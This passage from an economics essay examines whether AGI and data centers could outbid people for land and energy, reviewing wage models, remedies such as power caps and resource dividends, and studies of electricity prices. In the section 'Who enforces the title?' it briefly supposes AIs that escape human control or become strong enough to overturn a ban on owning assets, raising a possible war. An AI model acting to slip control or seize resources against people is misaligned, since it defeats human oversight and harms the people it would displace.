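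Thompson and colleagues say the theorem would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. Restrepo thinks any collective loss to workers would be limited in any case, in part because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

### Do rents have to rise?

The zone fails because land has become so expensive, and a more recent model gives a reason not to take that for granted. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, considers people who divide their spending between a good that automation makes ever cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land or grid connections, and everything else. Total rent on the fixed good is

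*pS* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*),

where *p* and *S* are the price and quantity of the fixed good, *M* is the economy's stock of general resources, *qX* is total spending on the automated good, and β/γ is how much people spend on the fixed good for each dollar they spend on everything else. Rent therefore rises with automation only if spending on the automated good falls.

Cheap software, for example, raises land rents if people soon have all the software they want and spend the savings on better locations. If they respond by buying so much more software that their total bill goes up, rents fall. (Song used AI heavily for the derivations and had yet to finish checking them by hand, but this equation follows directly from the preferences the model assumes.)

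This usefully corrects the idea that cheap AI output must by itself make land expensive. It is less effective against Newman's objection, because the automated sector in Song's basic model uses no land, so households bid for land only against one another, not against data centers. The model also leaves out wages.

### Where the fall stops

An earlier model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), includes wages, automation and a fixed factor. It divides work into tasks of varying complexity, and machines take over the simplest tasks first. Korinek and Suh count chips and chip factories as capital because investors can build more of them, though they expect both to be bottlenecks in the short term. The model treats land, minerals and sunlight as fixed.

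In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so they never take over all of them. Wages rise forever if no input is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

This happens because the fixed factor lowers the return on new machines, so investment eventually stops while automation continues. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until their labor is no longer scarce. This result is worse for workers than Barnett's in one way, because a moderate shortage of land or minerals is enough to end wage growth even if some tasks always remain for people.

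On the other hand, the same shortage limits how far wages fall. Investors stop adding machines when the return only just covers depreciation and the interest that savers demand, and in the model the wage settles at that return. Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs $100,000, and depreciation and interest come to 20% a year. The worker can then earn about $20,000. If the machine costs $5,000, the worker can earn about $1,000, which is below subsistence in most places. (These prices are only an illustration.)

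Brian Albrecht makes a related point about shares of income in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* Accumulating capital can eliminate labor's share only if the return on capital stays above this threshold however much capital there is, and that condition fails if production needs land. But workers could keep a lasting share of income and still earn very low wages.

So whether wages fall below the cost of living depends a good deal on how cheap a worker's replacement becomes, which can't be determined from the models. To estimate wages under full automation, Korinek and Suh take a formula that fits today's economy and adjust it until capital and labor are perfect substitutes. Trammell objects that there are many ways to adjust the formula, and each gives a different wage. He says Korinek agreed that nothing in particular justifies the one they used.

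Technical progress could also change the outcome. In another version of their model, which has no fixed factor, Korinek and Suh let machines automate research as well as production. Technology then improves faster and faster, and wages and output rise without limit. Korinek and Suh expect that fixed factors would eventually slow both production and research, but they do not combine the two versions, so their results don't show whether wages would fall below subsistence before better technology raised them.

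## Could ownership, law or new supply keep people from being outbid?

Even if scarce land lowers wages, Restrepo expects combined income from wages and land to rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

The hundredfold example from Barnett's formula supports his claim. Before AGI, people in the example earn $60 in wages and $10 in land rent. After labor and capital grow a hundredfold, the same people earn about $38 in wages and $631 in rent from their land, so their combined income rises more than ninefold.

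How much a person gains depends on how much land they own. The table compares what people could buy afterward with what they could buy before. It keeps the earlier assumptions that land makes up half of a farm's costs and that farming does not improve, so food costs 6.3 times as much as it did.

| Land owned, as a share of the average holding | Goods in general | Food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 times as much | 0.10 times as much |
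| One twenty-eighth | The same | 0.16 times as much |
| 60% | 6.3 times as much | The same |
| 100% | 9.6 times as much | 1.5 times as much |

Owning a very small plot is enough to let someone who has lost their wages buy as many phones and as much furniture as before, but they need more than half of an average holding to keep eating as well. Land ownership is very unequal in most countries, so many people could own less than that even while the average person gained a lot.

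A family that grows its own food on its own land doesn't need to match a data center's offer unless it has already sold the land. Restrepo's argument therefore depends heavily on whom "we" includes, since most people are born with their own labor but no land. The example shows that there would be enough income for everyone, but not that everyone would get some.

### Living without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) extend the argument from land to every other source of income. They expect most people to be much better off after full automation, living on investments, rent and government payments. They have a stake in this conclusion because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to join them.

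Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens can claim most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire as early as 50, on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. In the comparison, AIs take the place of the migrants, and all of humanity that of the citizens. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could fix Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

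More expensive land would reduce what the $150,000 could buy. Under Barnett's formula, raising output tenfold on the same land would take about 13 times as much labor and capital, and food would then cost about 2.8 times as much. The $150,000 would still buy as much food as $54,000 does now, which is plenty.

So the money would exist, but it is harder to say who would get it. Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", though they consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies. Their evidence is that developed countries spent less than a tenth of GDP on social programs in the early 20th century and now spend between 15% and 35%, even though the rich would presumably have preferred to spend less.

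That trend is real, but it comes from a period when governments needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. After full automation, a government could collect its revenue from a handful of AI companies. Qatar is also an awkward model because its wealth comes mostly from natural gas that the state controls, and the migrants who do most of the work have little claim to that wealth. A small group can live well off a resource it owns, but that doesn't help anyone outside the group, and most of the world's people do not live in a rich democracy.

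### What would be worth taxing?

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel talked with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, about how to share the gains from AI. Imas worries that people living on a basic income would depend on whoever wins the next election, whereas people can now earn income from their labor whoever is in power. An advantage of giving everyone shares in companies is that shares are property.

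One problem with shares is that nobody knows which ones will be valuable. Patel suggested that Anthropic's could become worthless while some robotics company takes over everything. Trammell would rather separate how a government raises the money from how it pays it out. It could levy a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and use the revenue to buy shares for people. He also thinks that modest savings would buy a lot, because capital productive enough to automate most work would earn very high returns or make most goods very cheap. This seems right for goods that machines can produce in any quantity, but it is less certain for land, whose price could rise as fast as the savings.

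Imas thinks a Georgist tax would not raise enough revenue. Such a tax, named after the 19th-century writer Henry George, applies to the value of land but not the buildings on it. Imas reasons that people value a house largely for being near other people, which may not matter in an economy run by machines.

He is probably right about suburban plots. But a tax on all land and natural resources would raise more money the scarcer those resources became. In the hundredfold example, land rents come to more than six times the output of the old economy, or more than eight times in the version where producers can't easily replace land with machines. If the tax raised very little, land would usually still be cheap, and data centers would not be pricing people out of it.

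Human company might still be scarce, and people with no land or shares could sell it. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more for a print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, while offers for the AI print stayed about the same. Imas thinks that buyers of the single copy were paying for a connection with the artist, and that many jobs involve some connection of this kind.

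Trammell doubts that such work will ever take a large share of spending. He imagines a Mongolian long ago predicting that once horses, yogurt and yurts became plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

### A cap or a dividend

Smith first proposed two of the remedies that he and Newman agreed on. He called a limit on data centers' electricity "the one simple super-regulation" that would stop AI from crowding people out. Alternatively, a government could nationalize natural resources and pay out the proceeds through something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. He thought this would be easier than collectivizing AI itself and would have the same result in the long run.

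A cap and a resource fund would leave people in quite different positions. Under a cap, the owners of AI can't bid for energy beyond a certain point, so energy stays affordable, compute stays scarce, and Smith's doctor keeps her patients and her fee. Society gives up whatever the extra AI would have produced, including better medicine. Under a resource fund, data centers can outbid everyone, and people receive the money. They may have no jobs, but their dividend rises with the rents, unlike a fixed cash benefit.

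A limit on data centers' electricity would also miss part of the competition Newman described, because mining robots and chip factories need land and power too. On Noahpinion, Smith now calls for laws that would cover land as well as energy, but they don't go as far as the hard cap on data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

A national limit would push some construction abroad. Benzell suggested in Empiricrafting's 2026 podcast interview, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, that investors facing strict rules would look for "the one dictator who's willing to accept $10 billion". Smith agreed that this could probably work, although the builders would have to secure electricity and truck in all their parts.

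Many Americans oppose data centers, but American politics has not produced the kind of limit Smith's argument needs. Watten, Bistline and Blanford's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) mentions bans introduced in state legislatures, moratoriums in numerous cities and towns, and a poll in which roughly 70% of Americans opposed having a data center near them. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. More than 300 organizations had joined by October, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), and Anthropic has said it will cover any increase in consumer prices caused by its data centers. But local bans move data centers elsewhere, and pledges about bills do not limit AI's total energy use.

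### The famine and the river

Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, writing on Noahpinion that "in reality, societies seem not to allow this". His own examples, the Indian famine and the Colorado River, complicate that claim.

India went on exporting grain during the famine of 1876–78, while millions of people starved. Hungry Indians could not outbid buyers abroad, and they could not vote out their British rulers. The government had the power to intervene, but it was committed to free trade, did not stop the exports, and offered far too little relief. Smith's confidence is therefore much better founded for voters in a country that taxes AI companies than for people whose government has no AI companies to tax or doesn't answer to them.

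Law explains more of what happens on the Colorado River than market forces do, though Smith attributes both examples to market forces that favored rich people far away. Western states generally give the first claim on water to whoever began using it earliest, and many of the earliest users were farmers. Cities usually pay much more for water than farmers do, so households would get more of the river if it went to the highest bidder.

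This makes the river a more hopeful precedent than Smith intended, at least for those who hold the rights. Legal claims have kept water from richer bidders for about a century. They protected the people who claimed the water first, which suggests that a law reserving land or energy for people would be much easier to pass before AI companies come to depend on those resources.

### Who enforces the title?

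None of these remedies would protect people against seizure. A deed protects a farmer only if the police will remove trespassers, and a resource fund pays dividends only if someone can force it to.

Smith told Empiricrafting that if people keep control of what AI produces, they will find "methods, and excuses of redistribution" that give everyone a good life. He doesn't promise this if people lose control of AI, but he still thinks AI would most likely treat them well.

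He would also refuse to let AIs own assets until they acted as though they really wanted to. At that point, he thinks, people might have to choose between granting the right and fighting a war they would lose. If so, the ban would last only until an AI was strong enough to challenge it. A cap on data centers might do more, because it could delay an AI that strong if governments enforced it early.

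### Can supply keep up?

If the supply of land and energy grew as fast as AI did, nobody would need to be outbid. If usable land and energy together grew tenfold in the hundredfold example, the wage would fall by 21% instead of 37%, and an hour's pay would buy a tenth as much of these resources as before instead of a hundredth. Land and energy would have to grow a hundredfold to prevent any fall.

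Some of the growth could happen where it would not bother anyone. Smith told Empiricrafting that once production is fully automated, AI could build its factories in the Arctic or on the moon. Until then, data centers need to be near power lines and suppliers, so they share a grid with households.

Early signs of competition could therefore show up in electricity bills, but researchers have not agreed on whether data centers raise or lower them. Watten and colleagues estimate that data centers lowered American household rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power plants that cost about the same however much power people use, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. New power plants also tend to be cheaper than the average existing one.

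A simple comparison of states could be misleading, because companies may choose to build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the length of the highways that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. They argue that, for a given population and GDP, the plan is related to today's power prices only through data centers. The plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centers were built, but a statistical test that allows for this still ruled out a price increase. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research group that Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?* describes as owned by utilities.

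Other researchers found small increases. EconoTimes reports that a team at MIT, using utility data from 2010 to 2024, estimated that data centers raised household prices by 2.1%, with larger effects at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania on 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. The researchers compared actual prices with estimated prices without the new data centers. By that measure, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays $1.70 more, which accounts for about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes that had similar bills before a data center opened and found a difference of about $0.90 a month, small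 enough to be due to chance.

The effect on households, whether good or bad, has probably been small so far, then, but it may grow. Storrow (2026) reports in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that American retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, although *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* attributes this to a range of regional causes, not just growing demand. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if utilities can't build fast enough.

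Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, studied what happens when supply is tight by modeling wholesale power markets hour by hour, with and without data centers. The model uses the cheapest available power plants first. They estimated that data centers had already raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6%, and that by 2028 the increase could be 20% with moderate construction or 50% if companies build everything they propose and use it heavily. (EconoTimes reported the paper's estimates in October as 6.9% by 2025 and 12.3% by 2028 in the preferred case.) Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. About half the extra money paid to generators would go to plants that could already sell their power profitably at the old price, so their owners gain much as landowners do in Barnett's formula.

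In Texas, new supply makes a large difference to how much data centers raise household power costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects there that would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household power costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or by 0.92 cents if companies can build new gas plants near the data centers. Regulators decide who pays to carry electricity to new data centers. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports an estimate by two Cornell researchers that data centers paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025, and that residents paid most of the rest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households bore more than their share.

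Electricity is a favorable test for the argument from new supply, because companies can build more power plants but not more farmland. Data centers also still use far less electricity than they do in the models. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 1,000 for 2030, which means average power would rise from 55 gigawatts to 114. The bodies of eight billion people use roughly 800 gigawatts, a level data centers would pass around 2044 if their use kept doubling at that pace. The first doubling provides some evidence about how quickly utilities respond and whom regulators charge, but very little about prices after a hundredfold expansion.

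It also covers only the effect on prices, not on wages. Data centers have mostly not affected the wages of the households in these studies, so an extra $1.70 a month is a nuisance. With AGI, the same data centers could raise the price of a household's electricity and take over the work that pays for it.
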